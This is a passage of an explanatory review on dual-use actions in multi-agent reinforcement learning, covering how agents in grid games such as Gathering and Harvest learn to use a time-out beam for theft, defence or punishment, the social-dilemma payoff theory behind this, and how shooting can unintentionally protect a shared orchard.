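# Dual-use actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when one action serves both cooperation and aggression

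## What does it mean for one action to serve both cooperation and aggression?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, computer programs called agents learn by trial and error in a world they share with other learners. These worlds are often small grid maps with food on them, and in many of them each agent has a short-range beam that can knock another agent out of play or take away some of its points. An agent can use the beam to protect a group or to rob one of its members, and an observer can seldom tell which from a single shot.

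An agent near an apple tree fires a beam that removes another agent from the map for a fixed number of steps, a penalty researchers call a time-out. If the shooter then eats the apples its rival was about to reach, the shot looks like theft. If the rival was about to strip the tree bare, and bare trees never regrow, the shot protected a food source both agents depend on. If the rival had spent the last few hundred steps eating while others did the work that makes apples grow, an onlooker might well call the shot punishment. The shooter's command and the length of the time-out are the same in all three cases.

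An action primitive is one of an agent's basic commands. A dual-use action is a primitive that can serve both a cooperative and an aggressive purpose. A learning agent has no stated intentions. It takes an action because doing so in similar situations tended to raise its later reward. "Purpose" is therefore shorthand for two things a researcher can check: the circumstances in which the agent takes the action, and the consequences that led to higher reward.

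### Learning among other learners

At each time step, an agent observes part of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It picks actions according to its policy, a function from observations to probabilities over actions. Learning means changing that function so that reward goes up. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two broad ways to do this. Some algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and then favour the best, while others adjust the probabilities directly. Neither approach requires anyone to tell the agent what the beam is for.

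Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the DeepMind paper that shaped most later work, used a default discount factor γ of 0.99. At that value, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. At γ = 0.9, it is worth practically nothing. The difference matters for any weapon because a shot uses up a step, and any apples it brings come later.

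The standard model of several agents in one world is the partially observable Markov game. It has a set of states, and each agent has a set of actions, a reward function, and an observation function that determines the agent's limited view. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after all the agents have acted. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions. In the grid worlds of Leibo and colleagues, each agent had eight actions: it could step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or use the beam. It saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so it could not see an agent approaching from behind.

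Each agent in these games collects its own reward, and the rewards need not add up to a constant, so all the agents can do well or badly together. Du and colleagues call such settings mixed-motive. They lie between team games, where all agents share one reward, and zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dual-use actions fit naturally in mixed-motive games because agents can have reasons both to take from one another, which teammates with a shared reward lack, and to protect something together, which opponents in a zero-sum game lack.

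Most of the experiments use independent learners, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment and does not reason about how they learn. This environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. For example, the value of firing a beam depends on how the target responds, and the target may still be learning whether to flee, dodge or shoot back. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as environment is correct when their policies are frozen, but incorrect for a training run in which all the agents change at once. Leibo and colleagues knowingly accept this defect because they want to describe what self-interested learners end up doing, not compute what such agents ought to do.

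### Greed and fear

"Cooperation" and "aggression" could easily become matters of taste. Game theory offers a way to pin them down, or at least to pin down the conflict between an agent's interest and the group's. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment (a traditional name, which has nothing to do with beams). If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

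1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives players two reasons to defect, greed and caution. Take R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 4 instead of 3, and greed favors the extra point. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 instead of 0, so caution favors it too. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does, and both players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, the only pair of fixed choices from which neither player gains by switching alone (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, in the survey *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent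 and Beyond*).

With other payoffs only one of the two motives remains. Leibo and colleagues give these three standard cases:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, two aggressors both get the lowest payoff, so a player facing an aggressor does better to give way. In Stag Hunt, a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

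In terms of apples and beams, greed is the temptation to remove a peaceful neighbour and eat alone, and fear is the danger of staying peaceful next to a neighbour who shoots. On that reading, the beam is the defecting move. But a beam can also change the payoffs. Suppose that any agent that defects against a cooperator afterwards loses 2 points to another agent's beam. T falls from 4 to 2, which is less than R, so greed disappears. Fear remains because P and S have not changed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. (This calculation leaves out what an agent gives up by shooting, which in practice may determine whether any agent does it.) A harm that an agent suffers because of what it did, and that may change its later behaviour, is a sanction. The same beam can therefore be the act of defection in one account of a game and a sanction against defection in another.

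The textbook inequalities assume that the two players are interchangeable, but they often aren't. For example, one agent may be faster or start nearer the food. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) handles this by giving each agent its own payoffs R, P, S and T and requiring the inequalities to hold for both.

### From moves to policies

An agent in a matrix game can choose "defect" as an action, but in a grid world it can only step, turn and shoot, so it has to learn how to defect. Leibo and colleagues write that "cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions." They therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of policies that count as cooperating and a separate set that count as defecting.

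A researcher tests whether the three parts together make a dilemma by filling in the old payoff table by experiment. Two policies from the cooperating set play the game from some starting state, and their average discounted return is R. Two policies from the defecting set give P. When one policy from each set plays, the cooperator's return is S and the defector's is T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four returns satisfy the four inequalities from some starting states.

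The formal way to sort policies into cooperators and defectors is to choose a measure of behaviour, α(π) for a policy π, and two thresholds. A policy counts as cooperating if its score lies below the lower threshold and as defecting if it lies above the upper one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is shots per 100 steps and the thresholds are 5 and 20. A policy that fires 3 times is then a cooperator, one that fires 30 times is a defector, and one that fires 12 times is neither. Leibo and colleagues leave a gap between the thresholds because cooperativeness in extended play is a matter of degree. In their experiments, they took cooperators from training conditions that had produced little shooting and defectors from conditions that had produced a great deal.

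Whether a game is a social dilemma therefore depends on how policies are sorted as well as on the map and its rules, and sorting them differently could change the answer. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids sorting policies by defining a Markov game as a social dilemma when its price of anarchy exceeds 1. The price of anarchy is the best total payoff the agents could reach together, divided by their total payoff at an equilibrium (usually the worst one). This definition is cleaner, but it requires finding the equilibria, which is very hard in games of this size. It also doesn't identify which behaviour in the game is aggressive, which is what we need to know about a beam. The standard view is still that the labels belong to policies. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) repeats it in a survey of cooperation games for agents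 built on language models.

If the view is right, dual use is normal in these games, and an action with only one social meaning would have to be designed deliberately. An agent has about eight primitive actions and must build every strategy from them. A step forward can take it to an apple, out of a narrow corridor so that a partner can pass, or into the corridor to block a rival. An agent that stands still may be waiting for another agent or obstructing it. Unlike these actions, the beam directly affects another agent, so its two uses are easier to see and its harm is easier to count.

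This principle is in some tension with the measure that Leibo and colleagues use. They score a policy's aggressiveness by how often it fires, corrected for the time during which both agents are in play, so every use of this one elementary action raises the score. The count is defensible in Gathering, their two-player apple game, because hitting a rival brings no reward in itself and competition over the apples is the only motive for firing. It would be misleading in a world with free riders, agents that take a shared benefit without contributing to it. There, a robber that fires ten times per hundred steps at whoever stands nearest the apples would get the same score as an enforcer that fires equally often at agents that never work, because the two differ only in when they fire and at whom.

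### More than two players

Enforcement makes more sense in a group, but the two-by-two table covers only two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a Schelling diagram, which plots two curves against the number of an agent's co-players who cooperate. One curve shows the agent's average return if it cooperates too, and the other shows its average return if it defects.

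Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, have the handiest notation. C(x) is the return of a cooperator with x cooperating co-players, and D(x) is the return of a defector with the same company. For N players the conditions for a dilemma become:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone cooperating beats cooperating alone.
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small, which is fear, or when x is large, which is greed, or both.

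With two players this gives back the old inequalities, because C(1) is R, C(0) is S, D(1) is T and D(0) is P. The exception is the rule against taking turns, 2R > T + S, which has no counterpart in the version for many players. (Readers who go on to the survey by Mu and colleagues should know that it attaches the words "fear" and "greed" the other way round in the many-player case.)

Hughes and colleagues applied the diagram to two five-player games that represent two kinds of dilemma. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply. Clean water is a public good that benefits everyone, including players who didn't help clear the waste, so players are tempted to leave the work to others. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. This makes the orchard a common-pool resource, a shared stock that each user depletes, and players are tempted to take too much.

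The two families can also differ in their motives. Guo and colleagues drew the curves for their own extended versions of both games, with five copies of a language model as the players. They told some copies to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, and ran each mixture three times. In the orchard game, defectors scored higher however many others cooperated, so both fear and greed were present. In the cleaning game, only greed was present. A lone cooperator among defectors scored higher than a defector in a group with no cooperators, because there are no apples without cleaning. Three runs per mixture is weak evidence for the exact shape of a curve, but fear was absent because of the game's rules, which would apply to other agents too.

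Whether firing the beam counts as defection depends on how researchers label agents. Leibo and colleagues label policies by how much they fire, so a policy that fires a lot is a defector by definition. Hughes and colleagues label agents by what they do to the resource. They created cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples where few were left, and free riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues label agents by the motive they wrote into the instructions. Under the last two schemes, an agent can fire any number of times and still be a cooperator, and researchers have to test whether its shots help the group.

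### What a beam affords

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book on the psychology of visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on both the object and the animal. A ledge as high as an adult's knee affords sitting to the adult but not to a small child. One object can also have several affordances at once. A stone, for example, can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall.

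Gibson also claims that an affordance does not change with the observer's needs, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone with no letter to send. By the same reasoning, a rival in the line of fire affords removal to both a thief and a guard. He adds that another person can give "reward or punishment", and that it is not always easy to perceive which is coming. An agent hit by a beam has the same difficulty, and its narrow field of view makes the difficulty worse.

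Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, formalized affordances for reinforcement learning. They define an intent as the distribution over next states that an action ought to produce. An action achieves its intent in a given state if the distance between this distribution and the actual one is at most a small number ε. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. The affordance is the set of all state-action pairs that meet this condition. For the intent "move left" on a grid, it contains the left-step action in every square except those against the left wall.

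The definition of an affordance doesn't involve reward. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should be going to sleep and would gain nothing from it. An analysis of dual use needs this separation between what an action can achieve and whether achieving it is rewarded. For the intent "the agent in front of me is out of play", the affordance consists of the beam command paired with the states in which a shot would remove another agent, whether the motive is greedy, prudent or public-spirited. However, the definition assumes a single agent whose own action determines the probabilities of what happens next. In a Markov game those probabilities depend on every agent's action, so a beam affords removal only as long as the target has not learned to step aside.

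Less has been written about affordances that arise between agents. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou, 2026) presents an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a robot can reason with, for things an agent can do only because another agent is present. For example, a robot too weak to lift a dishwasher can get it lifted by asking a stronger partner. "Exploitation" here means making use of another agent's abilities. Every pattern in the vocabulary is cooperative, and none covers what one agent can do to another against its interest. "Dual-use affordance" is therefore a descriptive label, rather than an established term, for a situation in which the same primitive action can be used to help or to harm. Most of the researchers whose experiments are relevant to it were studying something else.

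### Three kinds of dual use

The label covers cases that work differently, and evidence about one need not carry over to another.

Often an action has the same effect every time and only its purpose varies, as with the shot beside the apple tree. Theft, defence and punishment all use the same beam and differ only in the policy around the shot. A single shot does not reveal its purpose, but a record of many shots might, if it shows that the agent fires at idlers and spares workers. The kind of effect still matters. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a beam that fines the target by subtracting reward, and they contrast it with the time-out beam of the earlier *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Both beams hurt the target, but a time-out also removes it for a while, leaving the apples to the shooter. A fined rival can keep collecting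 apples. Fines are therefore probably less useful for theft, though not useless, since a rival may learn to avoid places where it loses reward.

The effect can also depend on what the beam hits. For example, a single "fire" command could dissolve waste when aimed at a river and stun an agent when aimed at one. The helpful and harmful uses are then different events, and anyone who sees the target knows which has occurred. In the terms of Khetarpal and colleagues, one action achieves two intents in two different sets of states. A pure example is hard to find, but the cleaning game of Guo and colleagues comes close, because a shot's effect depends on the agent's tool and the waste in front of it. An agent builds a tool from its last two pick-ups, which can form 16 ordered pairs. Seven of the pairs clean, each in a different way. Five clear light waste of one particular colour, and two turn darker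 waste lighter. The other nine do nothing, and none of the seven harms another agent. Dual use of this sort is the easiest to remove, since a designer can give the two effects separate commands. Splitting the command would not help where theft and punishment have the same effect on the same target.

In the remaining case, a selfish attack helps the group as a by-product. In a hypothetical orchard, three agents each eat one apple per step from a stock of 30, and two new apples grow per step as long as any are left. The stock shrinks by one each step, so the apples run out after about 30 steps, when each agent has eaten about 30. If the agents instead shoot one another to get a larger share, and one of the three is always off the map in a time-out, the other two eat exactly what grows back. Over 1,000 steps, with the time-outs spread evenly, each agent gets about 667 apples, even though it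 spends a third of the steps off the map.

No policy in that orchard needs to take the group into account. Each shooter is practising exclusion, keeping others away from part of a resource, and the stock survives because fewer agents are eating. The action has one purpose and two effects, so it fits the idea of dual use more loosely, but it is also the case most likely to mislead. A researcher who looked only at total apples eaten would conclude that the agents had learned to conserve. One way to test this is to retrain the agents with apples that stay scarce but regrow however few are left, so that there is nothing to conserve. An agent whose shots benefited it only by saving the stock should stop firing, whereas one that shot to get a bigger share would still have reason to shoot.

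## How do agents learn to use an action as a weapon?

Gathering, a two-player game by Leibo and colleagues, is the simplest setting in which agents shoot each other to get a larger share of the apples they collect. The agents move around a small map with a patch of apples. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a rival from the map for a fixed number of steps, but hits do not change either agent's score.

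Apples in Gathering grow back no matter how many the agents eat, so the agents have no stock to protect. They also have no shared work that one could leave to another. The beam is useful only for taking food from a rival or stopping a rival from doing the same. The game is therefore well suited to studying how agents learn to use a beam aggressively, but not to studying other uses.

### How an unrewarded shot gains value

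Leibo and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action there. The learning rate α determines how far each update moves the estimate. A neural network takes in the agent's view as pixels and outputs an estimate for each of the eight actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

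A shot earns no immediate reward (r = 0), but it can lead to a situation with apples and no rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent eats 0.2 apples a step while a rival is around. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 apples. If the rival disappears for 25 steps and the agent eats 0.4 apples a step until it returns, the discounted total is about 24.4. The hit that removes the rival is therefore worth 0 + 0.99 × 24.4, or about 24.2. If the agent's estimate for that shot was 20 and the learning rate α is 0.1, one success raises the estimate to about 20.4, and further successes push it towards 24.2. The same update rule then raises the estimates for the previous hit and for the turn that lined up the target, with a small discount at each step.

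An agent must fire the beam by chance before it can learn to use it as a weapon. At the start of training, all its actions are random, so one in eight fires the beam. The share of random actions falls steadily to 10%, which still produces a shot about every 80 steps. Researchers therefore can't infer what an agent has learned from a little shooting during training.

An agent can also learn to shoot by training with aggressive partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, includes a territory game with a bot that often attacks other players and tries to claim their resources. The bot got no special reward for shooting, but its training partners did, and the paper attributes the bot's aggression to them.

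### What a shot is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when an agent eats more by removing a rival. Apples appear at a rate of 0.4 per step, and one agent can eat at most 0.5 per step. Two peaceful agents share the apples equally, so each eats 0.2 per step. An agent that attacks spends 6 steps aiming, during which it eats nothing, and then has the map to itself for 25 steps.

Over those 31 steps, a peaceful agent would eat 6.2 apples. The attacker eats 25 × 0.4 = 10, so it gains 3.8. Put another way, aiming costs it 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 apples and the rival's absence brings 25 × 0.2 = 5 extra. Because the cost comes first, discounting shrinks the benefit more than the cost:

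| Discount factor | Apples lost while aiming | Extra apples while the rival is away | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 does better by not shooting its rival, even though shooting would bring it more apples in the end. The two choices break even at a discount factor just below 0.9.

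If apples arrive at 1 per step, each agent already eats as much as it can, so the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival and loses 3 apples while it aims. With these numbers, and without discounting, shooting stops producing a net gain once the arrival rate reaches about 0.8 apples per step.

At 0.4 apples a step, the attack doesn't reduce the total number of apples eaten. The rival eats the attacker's share during the 6 steps of aiming, and the attacker eats the rival's share afterwards, so the shot moves a net 3.8 apples from the rival to the attacker. The group eats fewer apples when a lone agent can't eat everything that grows, or when both agents are busy fighting. In the real game, fighting also delays regrowth, because an apple starts to regrow only after an agent has eaten it.

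The calculation also assumes that 6 steps of aiming are enough. If the rival learns to dodge and the attacker needs 25 steps, the attack's net return is zero without discounting and negative at any discount factor below 1.

### Scarcity

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents under many combinations of how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed rival stayed off the map. After 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, they measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or removed rivals stayed away longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

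The calculation above explains why agents leave each other alone when apples are plentiful, but only partly explains why they fire more as apples get scarcer still. Below 0.5 apples a step, halving the supply halves both the apples an agent forgoes by attacking and the apples it gains, so the net gain falls from 3.8 apples at 0.4 a step to 1.9 at 0.2. Agents probably fire more because they miss almost no apples while aiming. An agent next to a bare patch has nothing to eat while it waits, so it can spend that time hunting its rival.

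Other experiments had similar results, though none is a clean replication. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) built their own game in *MAgent*, a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents. Agents could either eat food or kill rivals to monopolise it. The trained agents rushed to the food first and tried to kill each other when two came close. The demonstration included no measurements and did not compare scarce with plentiful food.

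*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) comes closer to a comparison because it varies the crowding in a game called Survivor. When there were 225 agents, they gathered food and left each other alone. When there were 630, those near the food rushed to it, while those too far away to see any formed groups and attacked others. But the game also gave a reward of 1 for attacking as a group, so the agents far from food had a second reason to attack, which agents in Gathering do not have.

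*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* traces the change within a single training run. Its twelve agents began among plentiful apples, found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map in every episode, and only then started to shoot each other over the few apples left. The shooting also relieved pressure on the stock. Scarcity started the conflict, but as training went on, the agents learned to shoot even when apples were increasingly abundant.

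Results from games called "Gathering" aren't always comparable, because different versions supply apples at quite different rates. In the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies, two hits still remove a rival, here for 25 steps. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, each on a 25-step timer. That allows up to 4.8 apples a step, more than four agents could eat if each took one at every step, so two agents on such a map would have almost no need to compete for food.

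### Why a higher "conflict-cost" produces more conflict

Leibo and colleagues call the time a rival spends off the map the "conflict-cost", and they found more aggression where it was high. The target bears this cost, and the shooter gains more the longer the target is gone. In the illustrative game, without discounting, a removal of 3 steps would leave the attacker 0.6 apples worse off, while one of 25 steps would gain it 3.8 apples and one of 50 steps would gain it 8.8. A long removal also makes it more dangerous to stay peaceful beside a rival that shoots. A penalty on the shooter would instead discourage aggression.

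*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) reports a parallel in simulated populations that evolve. The agents receive no reward. They collect resources, reproduce, and pass slightly mutated copies of their neural networks to their offspring. Each agent can attack the nine squares in front of it and eat what a dead agent leaves behind. When the damage was halved, so that an attack no longer killed at once, the agents attacked much less often and spent more time eating, and populations grew larger. Halving the damage again had little further effect. Selection favours a weaker attack less because it benefits the attacker less. The match with Gathering is loose because these attackers are partly predators that live on what their victims carried, whereas a shooter in Gathering gets only the apples its rival leaves uneaten.

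### The dilemma behind the shooting

Leibo and colleagues measured a payoff table experimentally for each combination of settings. Some combinations produced no dilemma. Most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Fear arose because two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time.

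This account of fear depends on whether two agents can remove each other in the same step. They could in a later apple game, also called Gathering but with apples that regrow faster near other apples. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) reports that the agents learned to keep each other out of play, and neither could earn anything. An agent that held its fire would presumably have been removed anyway, so neither had anything to gain by stopping first. The researchers treated this deadlock as a fault in the game and removed it.

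The payoff tables are limited too, because they give the scores for agents that choose among already trained policies and leave out how hard each policy is to learn. The next results suggest that this difficulty matters a great deal.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues then kept the game the same and changed the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, fired more. This fits the calculation above, since a shot takes time now and brings apples later. The effect disappeared when apples grew back faster than an agent could eat them, and even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

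The second change was to the size of the store of recent steps that each agent learned from, which held either 100,000 steps (100 episodes) or a million. Agents with the larger store fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of a rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. If so, each attack becomes slower and less rewarding.

The paper's best-known result is that agents with larger neural networks fired more. The proposed explanation is that attacking is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit a moving rival twice it must account for the rival's position. A small network may learn only to collect apples. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not rule out others. For instance, a larger network might have learned everything sooner and had more of the 40 million steps left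 to discover the beam.

### When cooperation is the harder skill

The effect of network size reverses in Wolfpack, the paper's other game. Two wolf agents chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The same move ends every hunt, and whether it counts as a solo or shared success depends only on who is nearby. This is a milder form of dual use than the beam, because a wolf that hunts alone leaves its partner without a reward but doesn't attack it.

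A low average number of wolves per capture counted as defection. A higher bonus for joint captures and a wider radius both raised that average. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting beside it for the other. The payoff tables matched Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

| Change to the agents | Shooting in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
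|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Of the three changes, only network size has a different effect in each game. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone, which a wolf can do without paying attention to its partner. A larger network therefore makes cooperation easier to learn. Two games can both have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and still respond in opposite ways to the same change in the agents, so the payoffs alone don't predict the effect.

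Leibo and colleagues' explanation for the effect of patience in Gathering doesn't fit the Wolfpack result in the top row. They attribute the effect in Gathering to the delay between a shot and its benefit. In Wolfpack, the delayed option is to wait for a partner, so by the same logic patient wolves should hunt alone less often, but they hunted alone more often. Leibo and colleagues don't explain why.

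*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) separately tests the idea that agents may fail to cooperate because cooperation is hard to learn. Its game has no attack action. Two agents on a five-by-five grid can each forage a plant for 2 points or try to catch a stag. If they reach the stag together, each gets 25 points. An agent that reaches it alone loses 1. The researchers trained agents five times in each of eight versions of the game, in which the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement were each random or predictable.

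In five versions, the agents came close to hunting together consistently. In the other three, they almost always foraged and earned about 4 points between them out of a possible 50. The stag moved at random in all three. In the versions with a predictable stag, it walked towards the nearest agent, which presumably made it much easier for two agents to meet at the stag. Longer training and a search for better learning settings did not help, but the agents did learn to hunt when they first practised with plants that were worth nothing and lost half a point at every step. They kept hunting after the plants regained their value, though less reliably than in the five easier versions.

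Yasir and colleagues call foraging "risk-dominant", meaning it is the better choice for a player that has no idea what the other will do. With their payoffs, however, hunting is risk-dominant, because an agent whose partner was equally likely to hunt or forage would expect 12 points from hunting and 2 from foraging. Caution about the partner is therefore a weak explanation for the foraging. The difficulty of learning to hunt is a better one, because before either agent can hunt, stepping onto the stag usually loses a point, while a plant gives an immediate reward. Their broader claim, that more randomness leads to less cooperation, is less well supported. Agents failed to cooperate when only the stag's movement was random, but succeeded when its starting position was random as well.

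### Are more capable agents more aggressive?

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) state in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary for general readers, that agents able to carry out more complex strategies try to remove their rival more often at every level of scarcity. They report the opposite in Wolfpack, so the finding is not a general law about intelligence and aggression.

The evidence for such a law is also thin. The default network had two layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 parameters if every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer. The comparison shows what happens when a very small network gets somewhat larger in one game where attacking is harder than foraging. It doesn't show what happens once both skills are easy for the agent, when the difference in difficulty should matter less and the payoffs more.

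"Capable" also covers several different things, and they did not all have the same effect in Gathering. Agents that were more patient or had larger networks shot more, while those with a larger store of experience shot less. Later experiments don't settle the matter. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* includes plots of how agents with 5 hidden units fare among agents with two layers of 32, but draws no conclusion from them. Bejjani and colleagues also varied network size, but in a world where agents could not attack. Populations with the smallest networks all died out on a medium-sized map but did well on a larger one, so even the benefit of a bigger network depended on the map.

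Bejjani and colleagues tested how better senses affect attacks. On a 512-by-512 map, agents that could see the squares around them attacked less often than blind agents but killed more per attack. Sighted agents spent 1.5% of their actions on attacks and killed about 0.75 agents per attack, while blind agents spent 4.5% and killed about 0.38. Multiplying those averages gives roughly 11 kills per thousand actions for the sighted agents and 17 for the blind ones. The comparison isn't clean, because blind agents sometimes crowded together, where a single attack could kill several. The difference in attack rates was also much less consistent on smaller maps.

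Results are just as mixed in studies where agents have no weapon. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that agents overloaded a scarce shared resource more when they could learn from reward. Among language models, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models cooperate less, whereas *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that they cooperate more in one model family and about the same in another.

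The clearest counterexample with a beam comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). Unlike the independent learners in Gathering, its agents take into account that the other agent is learning too. In a two-player version of Cleanup, where a hit temporarily freezes the other player, they fired less than simpler learners and earned more. They cooperated with agents of their own kind but exploited simpler ones. The game probably explains part of the restraint. Removing a rival in Gathering just leaves more apples for the shooter, whereas freezing a player in Cleanup also stops it from cleaning the river, which can leave the shooter with fewer apples.

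## How can attacks end up protecting a shared resource?

In Gathering, apples grow back however many the agents eat, so a shot mostly lets one agent eat apples that another would have eaten. If apples grow only near other apples, the same shot can also keep an orchard alive, because the agent it hits can't eat during its time-out. The main evidence comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a 2017 paper by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues. The agents in that paper destroyed their food supply and later restored it, shooting each other more and more often during the recovery.

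### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents in an orchard for episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent scores 1 point for each apple it eats. An eaten apple is more likely to grow back when more apples remain within two squares of its spot. The chance per step is 10% with more than four apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Thinning out a dense patch can therefore slow its regrowth tenfold, and an agent that eats the last apple in a patch leaves it empty until the next episode.

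One hit from the beam removes the target for 25 steps without changing either agent's score. Gathering required two hits. Earlier experiments with people used a similar orchard but let players pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred a time-out because it affects play itself, not only the scores. Later papers call the game Harvest, and some replace the time-out with a fine.

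An agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest without destroying its supply. The agents can therefore learn restraint, but restraint is less rewarding when other agents are present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving an apple uneaten leads to six more apples later. A lone agent that eats it gains one apple and gives up six. If twelve agents share the later apples equally, the one that eats it gains one apple and gives up only half an apple. If an agent leaves the apple, a neighbour may also eat it at the next step.

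### Four measures of a group

An agent's score gives little information about the state of the whole orchard, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four group measures. Here N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the number of apples agent i eats.

| Measure | Definition | Values with 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | ΣRᵢ / T, the apples the group eats per step | 1.2 if each agent eats 100 apples |
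| Equality | 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N ΣRᵢ), or 1 minus the Gini coefficient | 1 if all eat the same; 1/12 if one agent eats everything |
| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents eat their apples | About 500 if they eat steadily throughout; about 100 if they finish everything in the first 200 steps |
| Peace | (NT − total steps spent in time-outs) / T, the average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody is hit; 11 after 40 hits |

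Sustainability is meaningful only alongside efficiency, since a group that ate only a few apples, all near the end of the episode, would score high. Peace counts time-outs, not shots or threats, so a territory would look perfectly peaceful if its owner had taught everyone else to stay away.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Perolat and colleagues divide training on an open map into three phases. The first, naivety, is the early period when apples are plentiful. Efficiency is near its peak, and peace rises as the agents stop firing, though part of that rise probably occurs only because a smaller share of their actions is random.

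The tragedy phase, in which the agents strip the orchard, begins at about episode 900. At the worst point, no apples are left halfway through a typical episode, and none can grow. Although each agent has become better at harvesting, the agents collect less than half as many apples as they did at the start of training, when they acted at random.

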